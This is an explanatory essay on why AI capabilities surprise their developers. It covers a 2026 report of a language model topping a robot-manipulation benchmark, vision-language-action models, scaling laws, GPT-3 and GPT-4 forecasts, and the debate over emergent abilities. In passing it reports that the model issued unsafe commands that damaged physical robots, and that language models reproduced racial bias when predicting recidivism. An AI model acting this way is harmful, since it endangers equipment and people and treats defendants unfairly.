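# Surprise and prediction in AI progress, from language models to robots

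## What a surprise is, and how language models and robot models are built

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) program very few of their systems' abilities by hand. They train a model on a large amount of data and then test what it can do, and the results have repeatedly surprised them. Language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, became able to do arithmetic quite abruptly as developers made them larger. Robot builders have also been too optimistic, delivering some machines years later than promised.

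In September 2026, *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose language model made by OpenAI, had come first on RoboDojo, a public benchmark of robot manipulation, ahead of 40 models built for robots. The benchmark has 42 simulated tabletop tasks, such as stacking blocks or fitting tubes into a rack. Astra completed 22.48% of its 2,100 attempts, against 19.34% for the best robot model, and the researchers gave it no robot training for the purpose. Its score was still low, with more than three in four attempts failing, but it was odd that a language model beat the models built for robots.

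Two months later, OpenAI broke up its stand-alone robotics team and moved the researchers into groups that work on general models. The company told Shao (2026, *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*) that at the start of the year its researchers had assumed the best route to robots was through models like Sora, its video generator.

Anyone who has to prepare for capable robots, such as someone writing safety rules or running a warehouse, needs to know how much warning to expect. If people could have predicted the Astra result, watching the field more closely would give them more time to prepare for the next one. Otherwise, they have to start preparing without knowing when it will come.

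### What counts as a surprise

A surprise is an outcome that the builders considered unlikely beforehand, or appear to have considered unlikely, judging by their recorded plans and statements. The size of the advance doesn't matter, so a huge gain that the builders forecast correctly is not a surprise. A robot's failure to appear in the year its makers predicted also counts as a surprise.

AI developers seldom write down how likely they think an outcome is, so we often have to infer their expectations from their plans, which can be ambiguous. OpenAI wound down its first robotics team in 2020 and rebuilt one in 2024. Rebuilding the team is some evidence that OpenAI expected robots to need their own research, but the company also wanted to build hardware, which would require a robotics team whatever it believed about models.

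Builders can be wrong about which ability appears, about when it appears, or about what the system does with it. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, described something close to all three in language models:

- **Which ability.** A model accepts any text as input, so an ability can stay unknown until somebody happens to type the request that brings it out. The makers of AI Dungeon, a fantasy game, adapted OpenAI's GPT-3 for role-play, and players found that with the right inputs it would discuss any topic at all.
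- **When.** Performance on one particular task can jump at some model size even while general performance improves smoothly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where a single day is harder to forecast than a seasonal average.
- **What the system does.** Even with the model, the input and the task all fixed, the output is hard to predict.

The scheme applies fairly well to robots, though it takes some care to say what a designer left open. In one of the RoboDojo trials, a tube in Astra's gripper blocked a camera's view of the rack, and Astra moved the camera on its other wrist to get a better look. Zhang and colleagues had given the model instructions that included advice to use an idle wrist camera this way. Although the move resembles a strategy nobody specified, they say it is no evidence of unguided discovery.

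An event that nobody predicted may still have been predictable. We can check the record for forecasts, but whether a forecast was possible depends on the evidence available at the time, which people may not have looked at. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested general models on several robot bodies. They found that these models still could not control humanoid robots without a pretrained policy, but that newer models had made real gains in direct manipulation. The researchers expected future models to do better. So at least one laboratory had published a relevant trend two months before the Astra result, though this was far from predicting that a language model would top a leaderboard in September.

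Four questions help to sort out any claimed surprise:

1. What did the builders expect, and where did they record it?
2. What happened, and under what test conditions?
3. What earlier evidence pointed to the outcome?
4. Did anyone claim to be surprised only afterwards?

OpenAI's account of its own change of mind does poorly on the last of these. In November, a spokesperson described what researchers had assumed at the start of the year. By then, Shao reports, the company had dropped Sora and was under pressure to control costs, and its operating losses had reportedly reached $10.9 billion in the most recent quarter. A company with financial reasons to close a team may well say that a discovery led to the closure. The account could still be true, but it is weak evidence of what anyone believed before Astra existed.

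### Training on text, rewards and demonstrations

Language models and robot models are built in mostly the same way. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model. Software feeds the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers repeat this over an enormous amount of human writing.

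Loss measures how badly a model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct answer. The loss is about 0.69 if that probability was one half, and about 2.30 if it was one tenth. A model's overall loss is the average over a large body of text, and lower is better. It falls so regularly as developers add data, computing power and model size that they can forecast it with fitted formulas called scaling laws. But people want models to do downstream tasks, meaning specific jobs such as adding numbers or writing a program, and each task is a tiny part of what the loss averages over. Ganguli and colleagues observe that performance on a specific task can change rapidly even while the overall loss changes smoothly.

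In reinforcement learning (RL), a model learns by trial and error instead of from text. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines two terms needed to describe it. A policy is a mapping from states to actions, written π(u | x), the probability of taking action u in state x. In a robot, the policy is the part of the system that turns sensor readings into the next action. A reward is a number that the learner receives at each step and that defines its goal. Training runs the policy, collects the rewards and changes the policy to make behaviour that earned more reward more likely.

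Nobody tells the learner which action was correct. The reward may also come late, as in chess, where the result comes only at the end and training must assign credit among many moves. The designer specifies the reward but not the behaviour, which makes RL useful for problems the designer cannot solve and also allows RL systems to do things the designer did not have in mind.

Trial and error on a real robot is risky, and a reward for "the shirt is neatly folded" is hard to write. Learning from human demonstrations avoids the reward entirely and reduces the risk, which is why *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robot-learning library, calls it a pragmatic alternative. A person steers the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then raises the probability that the policy gives to the recorded movements. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey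 of the field, writes the quantity to minimise as

L = −E[log π(a | h, g)],

where a is the demonstrated action, h the history of observations, g the task, and E the average over all demonstrations. This has the same form as the loss in pretraining, with movements in place of words.

Each action a robot takes changes the situation it faces next. If its gripper drifts a centimetre from the demonstrated path, it may soon reach a position that is not in the recorded demonstrations, where its next movement is likely to be worse. A policy can therefore have a low loss on the recorded data and still fail at the task.

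Developers can also train and test a policy in simulation, where software computes how objects move and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The main advantage is scale. Zhang and colleagues ran their 2,100 trials in simulation because real trials are slow and putting dozens of rival models on the same physical robot would have been impractical. However, simulated results are only as reliable as the simulator's physics. Gammelli and colleagues note that friction and contact, which determine whether a cup stays in the hand, are often difficult to model accurately. A high score in simulation is therefore only indirect evidence of how well a policy would work in a real kitchen.

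### From camera image to motor command

A vision-language-action model (VLA) combines several of these methods. Its developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from images and text on the web, and train it further on recordings of robots until it outputs movements. One well-documented example is π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the model controls a wheeled robot with two arms in homes that were not in its training data. Suppose someone tells this robot to "put the cup in the sink".

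The robot has four cameras, one facing forward, one facing backward and one on each wrist. An encoder turns their images into tokens. The positions of the robot's joints and grippers are written as text tokens alongside the instruction, and the model receives everything as one long sequence.

The model first outputs a short piece of text that names the next step. In one trial, people gave the command "place the dishes in the sink" and the model produced "pick up the cup". For the instruction about a single cup, the first step would presumably be the same, and the next would be to place the cup in the sink.

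The next output is movement. A smaller network attached to the main model, which the developers call the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them in ten passes into an action chunk, a short series of movements. Black and colleagues write the two stages as

π(a, s | o, ℓ) = π(a | o, s) × π(s | o, ℓ),

with o for the observations, ℓ for the instruction, s for the step in words and a for the action chunk (they use a different symbol for s). The movements depend on the step and no longer on the original instruction. If the model picks the wrong step, perfect motor control will carry out the wrong job.

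Each action in the chunk is a list of 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot. The numbers are target positions for the arms, grippers and torso, and target speeds for the wheeled base. The model supplies 50 of these lists for every second of movement. A simple controller then drives the motors, pushing each joint harder the further it is from its target and damping the motion so that it does not overshoot. No separate software plans a path or checks for collisions.

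Then the cycle starts again with new images. In π0.7, a later model from the same company, a chunk covers 50 steps, but the robot carries out only 15 or 25 of them before switching to a new chunk. On a robot that runs at 50 steps a second, the switch happens every 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) also simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that the arm would keep moving smoothly while the model computes.

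Astra worked differently on RoboDojo, where the language model itself was the policy. It received camera images and the state of the arms, and it output a target position for a gripper, in metres and degrees. Conventional software with no learned components then calculated the joint angles needed to reach that position. Astra used no action expert and no demonstrations in the main test.

### Where robots differ from text

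Robot data is scarce because people write down sentences all the time but hardly ever write down movements. OpenAI cofounder Wojciech Zaremba later cited this shortage as one reason for closing the company's first robotics team. For π0.5, Black and colleagues had about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. They added other material, such as recordings from other kinds of robot and captioned images from the web, which made up 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training.

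Removing the recordings from other robots made the robot significantly worse at household chores. Removing the web data made no significant difference to the chores, but the robot became much worse at following instructions about kinds of object it had not met in training. General knowledge from the web seems to help a robot recognize an object such as a cup, but it is less clear that it helps the robot grip it.

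Robot models also have to respond faster than chatbots, because a robot that has started to fall can't wait a minute for an answer, as a chatbot user can. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a drone that updates its map about twice a second and runs its route planner about 10 times a second, while its flight controller runs around 200 times a second and its motion sensors can take up to 1,000 readings a second. Large language models are far too slow for the faster of these rates. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) reports that 30 seconds of simulated locomotion took 250 calls to Astra. The calls averaged 39.86 seconds each, so they would take nearly three hours if made one after another. The researchers paused the simulated physics during each call, which is impossible with a real robot.

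Contact forces have no close counterpart in text. A camera image shows where a cup is but gives little information about how hard to squeeze it, and π0.5 takes in images and joint positions but no touch measurements. Zhang and colleagues saw Astra lift to the wrong height, approach at the wrong angle or correct itself too late, even when it seemed to understand the task. They describe this as a weakness in physical commonsense, an implicit grasp of contact, force and collision. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell from their trials whether the cause was missing knowledge, poor perception or the limits of the interface through which Astra gave its commands.

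Finally, a bad movement can break the robot, unlike a bad sentence, which can be deleted. Zhang and colleagues also tried to run the benchmark's official protocol on physical robots, but stopped after Astra repeatedly issued unsafe commands, some of which damaged the hardware. No one was hurt. The trials they had completed were too few and too selective to yield an official score, so forecasters have 2,100 simulated attempts to work from and only a handful of real ones.

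## GPT-3 and GPT-4: predictable loss, unpredicted skills

Forecasters of language models have had far more information to use than forecasters of robots. Since 2020 they have had a formula that gives a model's loss from its size, and OpenAI later used a similar one to predict GPT-4's loss from training runs thousands of times smaller. Neither formula was much help in predicting which skills the larger models would have.

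### A formula for loss

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models that ranged from 768 parameters (another word for weights) to 1.5 billion. When a model had plenty of text and trained until it more or less stopped improving, its loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (N_c / N)^α

- L is the loss on text that the model did not see in training.
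- N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only turn tokens and their positions into numbers.
- N_c is a constant of about 8.8 × 10^13, which the researchers fitted to their results. It depends on how the software splits text into tokens and has no deeper meaning.
- α is the exponent, about 0.076, which sets how fast the loss falls as the model grows.

For a model with 1 billion parameters, N_c / N is 88,000, and raising that to the power 0.076 gives a loss of 2.38. With 10 billion parameters, the loss is 1.99. The second loss is 10^−0.076, or 0.84, times the first, so making a model ten times larger cuts its loss by about 16%, whatever its starting size. The geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct next token rises from about 9% for the smaller model to about 14% for the larger one.

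Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and for computing power, with an exponent of 0.050. The gains shrink if a developer enlarges the model without adding text. A model eight times larger needs roughly five times as much text to avoid this. The curve must also flatten eventually, since no model can predict human writing perfectly.

The formula describes a pattern without explaining it. Six years later, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, wrote that no existing theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model. They proposed the first theory that could, for the case where the amount of text is the limit. It derives the exponent from how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with distance, and how quickly uncertainty about the next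 token falls as the model sees more of the preceding text. Its predictions matched the results of models they trained on two collections of text. Until then, developers had been spending heavily on a trend that nobody could derive, with no theoretical way of knowing where it would stop.

### What GPT-3 could do

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as the largest model behind the formula. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes the training of GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, the smallest with 125 million parameters. The loss stayed on or very close to the power law as computing power grew roughly another hundredfold, as GPT-3's builders had expected.

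Brown and colleagues also expected in-context learning, at least to some extent. GPT-3's predecessor, GPT-2, could already pick up a task from examples in its input, but badly, scoring 4% on a set of factual questions called Natural Questions. They reasoned that this ability might improve with size as the loss did, and they present GPT-3 as a test of that hypothesis. Because the hypothesis appears in the same paper as the results, it is weaker evidence of what they expected than a forecast published beforehand. GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions when given examples, still below the 36.6% of a smaller model trained specifically for such questions.

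An invented task shows the ability more clearly. The researchers put a random character between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and asked GPT-3 for the original. It recovered the word 8% of the time with only an instruction, 45% with one example and 67% with a hundred. Such strings are unlikely to be common on the web, so the model probably learned the task from the examples.

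Some researchers outside OpenAI had expected much less from larger models. Doubling a model's size had recently added only 1.5% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues quote critics who concluded that further expansion "is not the path forward". GPT-3 raised the best score from 68% to 76% without examples and to 86% with them. Part of the gain from adding examples came from the format, because they showed that the answer had to be a single word.

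Arithmetic accuracy rose much more steeply than the loss fell. Every model with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 1% on three-digit addition. The two largest models compare as follows.

| Task | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about half | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about half | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 8% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
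| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Four-digit addition | under 10% | about 25% |

The Kaplan formula predicts a fall in loss of about 18% for this increase in size, but no one could have predicted from that figure that accuracy on three-digit addition would rise from 8% to 80%. The scores of models under 6 billion parameters on the task would also have given a developer no reason to expect it. The 13-billion-parameter model gave a better clue, since it already got about half of two-digit sums right.

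GPT-3 seems not to have simply memorised the sums. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their three-digit problems and found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. They could have missed some, because they searched for only two ways of writing each problem. But the model's mistakes also looked like errors in calculation. For example, it often failed to carry a 1.

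Brown and colleagues found that performance on most tasks improved relatively smoothly with model size. On one test, judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the full-size GPT-3 did no better than chance.

### Skills found during training and after release

None of the nine groups of tests in the GPT-3 paper covers programming, but GPT-3 could write simple programs. The Washington Post article *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023) describes a conference talk by Dario Amodei, a former vice president of research at OpenAI who had left to co-found Anthropic. He said that OpenAI found during training that GPT-3 could speak Italian and write Python. The company had expected neither. After the release, it learned from a user's tweet that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. Amodei concluded that a developer has to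 put a model in front of a million people to discover some of its abilities. He worried that a company could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

GPT-3's Italian is the least convincing of these surprises. Brown and colleagues report that GPT-2 could translate some French even though OpenAI had filtered its training data for English, leaving only 10 megabytes of French. OpenAI deliberately included more text in other languages for GPT-3, so it had good reason to expect the model to know some Italian.

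The evidence of surprise is stronger for Python. In *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), a published conversation, Amodei said that the model's ability to write Python "really surprised" him, because the conventional wisdom was that such models could not reason at all. OpenAI had made no special effort to teach the skill, and only about 0.1% to 1% of the data it had scraped from the web was Python. He took this as a sign that larger models trained on more code would become much better programmers, and later models did. However, he gave this account three years later, while running a company that argues for caution partly because models are unpredictable. Without a record from 2020, it is hard to say how unlikely the team had thought any of these skills were.

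The pseudonymous writer Gwern offers some independent support for the idea that the published tests missed a lot. In *Scaling hypothesis*, Gwern urged people to read samples of GPT-3's output because the usual benchmark graphs gave a poor sense of its range of abilities.

### Why a smooth average can hide a new skill

Ganguli and colleagues contrasted smooth overall loss with sudden specific abilities, partly using GPT-3's arithmetic as evidence. Several of them had worked on the scaling laws and on GPT-3, so their paper is not independent evidence about either. But it also uses results from other laboratories. DeepMind's Gopher, at its full size of 280 billion parameters, answered 60% of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%. The full model is more than 40 times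 larger than those versions, so the rise between them may have been gradual. The success rate of Google's programming models rose from 6% to 13% when they grew from 68 billion to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

A made-up example shows how this can happen while the loss stays smooth. Suppose one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model goes from giving the right answer a probability of 1% to giving it 100%. The loss on that token falls by 4.6, but the average over all tokens falls by only 0.000046. That drop is too small to notice on a graph of the loss, even though the model has learned to do sums. Researchers dispute whether the jumps in test scores are real or come from how the tests are scored, but either way the average loss is a poor guide to a rare skill.

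The paper includes two experiments on harmful behaviour. In the first, Ganguli and colleagues had their models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They chose this task because nobody had trained the models to do it, and because they thought nobody should use a language model for it. They gave the models short descriptions of defendants, worded as in an earlier study with human volunteers.

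Accuracy rose with size and reached 63% for the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters. COMPAS, a commercial risk-scoring program, reached 66% on the same data. The models also shared its racial bias. COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants at 1.92 times the rate for white defendants. For the largest language model, the ratio was 1.5 when the defendant's description left out race and 2.21 when it included it. The experiment shows that a model can have a seriously flawed ability that its developers never thought to look for.

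In the second experiment, the researchers measured how toxic (rude or disrespectful) the models' output was and found that toxicity increased smoothly with model size. This is odd evidence of unpredictability, because a developer can extrapolate a smooth trend once someone has measured it. It supports the narrower point that a falling loss does not mean every kind of behaviour is getting better.

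Ganguli and colleagues also explain why developers build such models anyway. If loss is predictable and a lower loss tends to mean a more useful model, a company can estimate what it will get for its money, which it cannot do for most research. It then commits to a large model before anyone knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

### An ability that nobody had asked for

A developer can also miss an ability in a finished model for a long time. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, January 2022) appeared some 20 months after the GPT-3 paper. It showed that existing models could solve many more maths problems if they wrote out their working. Chain-of-thought prompting changes only the examples in the model's input. An ordinary example pairs a question with its answer, and Wei and colleagues added the steps in between. In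 one example, the steps are that Roger starts with 5 tennis balls, 2 cans of 3 balls make 6 more, and 5 + 6 = 11.

They wrote eight such examples and used them with several families of models, without changing any weights. The examples more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The largest PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat the previous best system, a version of GPT-3 with extra training and a separate program to check its answers.

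The researchers also tested whether the written steps caused the improvement. The improvement disappeared when the model produced a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra computation but no reasoning. It also disappeared when the steps came after the answer. Evidently the model was using the steps to reach its answer.

The method helped only at around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than with ordinary examples, so anyone who had tried the method on a small model first would probably have concluded that it was harmful. Ordinary tests had suggested that size alone did little for this kind of reasoning. Those flat results reflected both the model and how researchers asked the questions, and large models did better when the questions were asked in a better way.

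*Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) recounts that earlier researchers had already used intermediate steps, which they called scratchpads, to improve models' reasoning, particularly on computer programs. Wei and colleagues showed that a large general model needed only a few examples to produce such steps. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) notes that the instruction "Let's think step by step" is enough to produce the same behaviour without any examples.

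Matuschak (2023), in *Emergent capabilities of large foundation models often surprise their creators*, gives chain-of-thought reasoning as an example of an ability that people found long after GPT-3's development. This is broadly right, but the GPT-3 models that Wei and colleagues used were probably later versions with further training, so the original model may have lacked some of the ability.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

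The best evidence that developers can forecast specific skills comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI first predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its own code, which it had kept out of the training data. It used the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where C is the computing power used in training, a and b are fitted constants, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The runs behind the fit used at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and reports that it was highly accurate.

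It then tried to predict a skill. HumanEval is a set of problems that ask a model to write short Python functions, and the pass rate is the share of attempts that work. From models with at most a thousandth of the computing power, OpenAI fitted

−E[log(pass rate)] = A × C^(−k),

where E is the average over the problems and A and k are positive constants. The logarithm makes early progress visible. Suppose a small model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts and a larger one solves it once in 100. A test that allowed one attempt would most likely record two failures, but the logarithms, −6.9 and −4.6, show a clear improvement.

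OpenAI recorded its predictions before training finished. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The report shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. OpenAI says its predictions for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate. The main exception was the easiest group, on which GPT-4 scored lower than predicted.

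This success shows that a specific skill can be predictable well in advance. But the method works only if the small models sometimes succeed. OpenAI limited the fit to problems that every model could solve at least once in a large number of attempts, because a pass rate of zero has no logarithm. That excludes abilities that small models lack entirely, which are the ones people most want to predict. Outsiders also cannot check the predictions, because OpenAI did not publish them before the report and did not disclose GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it.

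The Hindsight Neglect task tests whether a model can judge if a bet was worth taking, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been getting worse at this task, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. A forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do even worse. OpenAI gives this as an example of a capability that remains hard to predict.

The GPT-4 Technical Report's section on prediction does not cover the exams that made GPT-4 famous, where its results were very uneven. On a simulated bar exam, GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored around the bottom 10%. On the Advanced Placement exam in English literature, both models got 2 out of 5. OpenAI wrote that it planned to register predictions for a wider range of capabilities before training future models, and hoped others would do the same.

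### What developers claimed in 2025 and 2026

Developers have continued to describe their models as predictable overall and unpredictable in detail. Amodei called them "very unpredictable" at the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025 and said that developers "grow them more than we build them". In January 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quoted an essay in which he argued that, if progress continued at its exponential rate, AI would be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. He said that this was not certain but that the trend had a decade-long track record. His forecast goes well beyond what a scaling law supports, because a formula for loss does not specify the loss at which a model would become better than humans, or the order in which particular skills would arrive.

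Researchers outside the companies have made some progress in predicting performance on individual tasks. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) at New York University found that performance on some tasks improves steadily as models grow, while on others it levels off or gets worse, so no single type of curve fits them all. They instead trained a neural network on the records of publicly available models to predict future accuracy. Across 66 tasks, its average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for the S-shaped curves used as a baseline. The network relies partly on a model's earlier scores on a task, so it cannot predict a skill that nobody has tested.

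## The dispute over sudden abilities, and why jumps are hard to predict

GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% to 80% between its two largest sizes, while its loss fell smoothly. Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether such jumps are real changes in the models or come from the way people score them. If a jump comes from the scoring, a forecaster could in principle predict it by tracking a measure that changes more smoothly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the suddenness as contested.

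### The claim that abilities emerge

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the scores of smaller models. On a graph of score against model size, the line stays near chance up to some size and then climbs well above it. They collected dozens of examples, mostly from other researchers' results.

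| Ability | Model | Parameters when it first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition, after training to write out the steps | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| School maths problems, with chain-of-thought prompting | LaMDA | 68 billion |
| Academic questions (MMLU) | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
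| Questions that invite common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

These sizes differ by a factor of more than 10,000, so there is no single size at which models become capable. For some entries, "first appeared" also overstates what the model could do. At 13 billion parameters, GPT-3 still got more than nine in ten three-digit additions wrong.

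Many of the examples came from BIG-bench, a collection of tests that researchers built together to find out what language models could do. *Beyond the Imitation Game* (2023), the paper that introduced it, describes 204 tasks from 450 authors at 132 institutions. Models improved abruptly at unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian and turning phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling. The paper reports that tasks with a "breakthrough" at some model size often had several steps or components, or used brittle scoring.

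At least one jump went against the explanation a model's builders had offered for an earlier failure. When GPT-3 failed to judge whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, Brown and colleagues suggested that its architecture or training objective might be to blame. They proposed training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Wei and colleagues point out that Google's PaLM later scored above chance on the task with the same basic design as GPT-3 and three times as many parameters.

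This is better evidence of surprise than most general statements about it. For example, *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (Nolfi, 2023) says that the models' abilities surprised even their developers, and cites the GPT-3 paper for this. But that paper presents learning from examples as something the researchers had set out to test.

### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that models improve gradually but that the scoring makes the improvement look sudden. Suppose a correct answer is five tokens long and the test gives credit only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5.

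| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 0.03% |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 77% |

A model with a per-token accuracy of 0.2 would succeed about three times in 10,000. It would almost certainly score zero on a test with a few hundred questions, and so appear to have no ability at all. A gap between model sizes can have a similar effect. Nobody trained a GPT-3 between 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, so even gradual improvement between those sizes would look like a sudden jump.

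The researchers tested the idea on the four GPT-3 models that OpenAI then offered through its public interface, which had between 350 million and 175 billion parameters. They asked each model to multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same outputs in two ways. When only a perfect answer counted, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they counted how many tokens they would have to change, add or delete to correct each answer, performance improved smoothly with size. They also wrote many more test questions and found that even the smallest model got more sums exactly right than chance would explain.

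For BIG-bench, the researchers worked from published results. At most 5 of its 39 scoring methods produced apparent jumps. More than 92% of the jumps that Wei had labelled by hand appeared under just two all-or-nothing methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the correct text, and the other only for giving the highest probability to the correct option. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-bench results used these two methods. The researchers could test LaMDA more directly because its outputs were public. On multiple-choice tasks where LaMDA had seemed to jump, the jumps disappeared when the researchers switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the model's probabilities and the right answer.

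The researchers also created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported emergent abilities before. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff they had picked, the networks seemed to gain the ability suddenly.

Finally, they suggested that some jumps were flukes. By their count, BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring methods and 10 families of models. That makes tens of thousands of combinations, and a few of them would look like jumps by chance.

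In *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer said that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His paper is more careful, stating that language models may still have emergent abilities and that only some of the claimed ones appear to be mirages.

The two sides also agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring might hide gradual improvement. On six BIG-bench tasks where scores jumped, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell as models got larger, even among models that scored no better than guessing. They still thought scoring was at best an incomplete explanation, partly because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tasks, where partial credit doesn't arise. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that multiple-choice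 scoring is itself all-or-nothing, since a small change in probability can turn a wrong choice into a right one.

### What a smoother score leaves out

A sum with a single wrong digit is usually useless to the person who asked for it. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) note in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that in many practical and policy settings, the measure people care about may be all-or-nothing. Robot success rates also count only completed tasks. If putting a cup in the sink takes five steps and a robot manages each with probability 0.8, the cup reaches the sink about a third of the time. Engineers could raise that probability gradually to 0.95, but the owner would see the robot go from usually failing to succeeding about 77% of the time.

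The smooth quantity also helps with prediction only if somebody measures it beforehand. A developer has to think of the task, write questions with known answers, and measure the probability that small models give to those answers. OpenAI did this for GPT-4's programming problems, but nobody seems to have done it for GPT-3's ability to write Python. Outsiders often can't see the probabilities. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, for example, could not re-score PaLM or Gopher because those models were private.

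Even a forecaster with the right measurements has to convert them into a success rate, and small errors grow in the conversion. A model with 99% per-token accuracy gets a whole 50-token answer right 61% of the time, but one with 98% accuracy does so only 36% of the time. Wei and colleagues had smooth measurements of the loss for their six tasks, but wrote that these did not let them predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

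All-or-nothing scoring also explains only part of GPT-3's jump. If a three-digit addition has a three-digit answer and errors in each digit are independent, a score of 8% implies that the smaller model got each digit right 43% of the time, and a score of 80% implies 93% for the larger one. The scoring made the rise look steeper, but accuracy on single digits would still have more than doubled while the overall loss fell by less than a fifth, so something about addition improved much faster than the average. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists also thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

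### When the wrong answers move too

Multiple-choice tests have a further problem that a smoother score does not fix. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the problem to the probabilities that models give the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 3% and the most likely wrong option 2%, with the rest spread over everything else it could have written. It picks the right option. A larger model gives the right option 6% but the same wrong option 8%, so it gets the question wrong even though its loss on the right answer is lower.

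They tested five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they calculated how closely the models' performance tracked the computing power used to train them. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability tracked computing power closely (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of questions. They then brought in the wrong answers by dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options. The correlation stayed that high for only about 40% of questions. That share fell further when they scored each question as right or wrong.

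The Brier score did little or nothing to restore the relationship. This is awkward for the earlier paper, which has the same lead author and recommended continuous scores such as this one for forecasting. A jump can disappear under the Brier score while the results remain hard to predict. The researchers suggest that forecasters could also fit trends to the probabilities that models assign to the wrong options. Better measurement may eventually make the results easier to predict, but that will take much more than changing the scoring rule.

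### Several skills at once

Some tasks need several skills, and a model that lacks one of them may fail completely. A model with four of the five necessary skills would then score the same as one with none. Michaud and colleagues hypothesize that training text consists of many small, separate skills, and that larger networks have room to learn more of them. A hard task would become possible once a model had learned every skill the task requires. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call this hypothesis interesting and say it needs more study.

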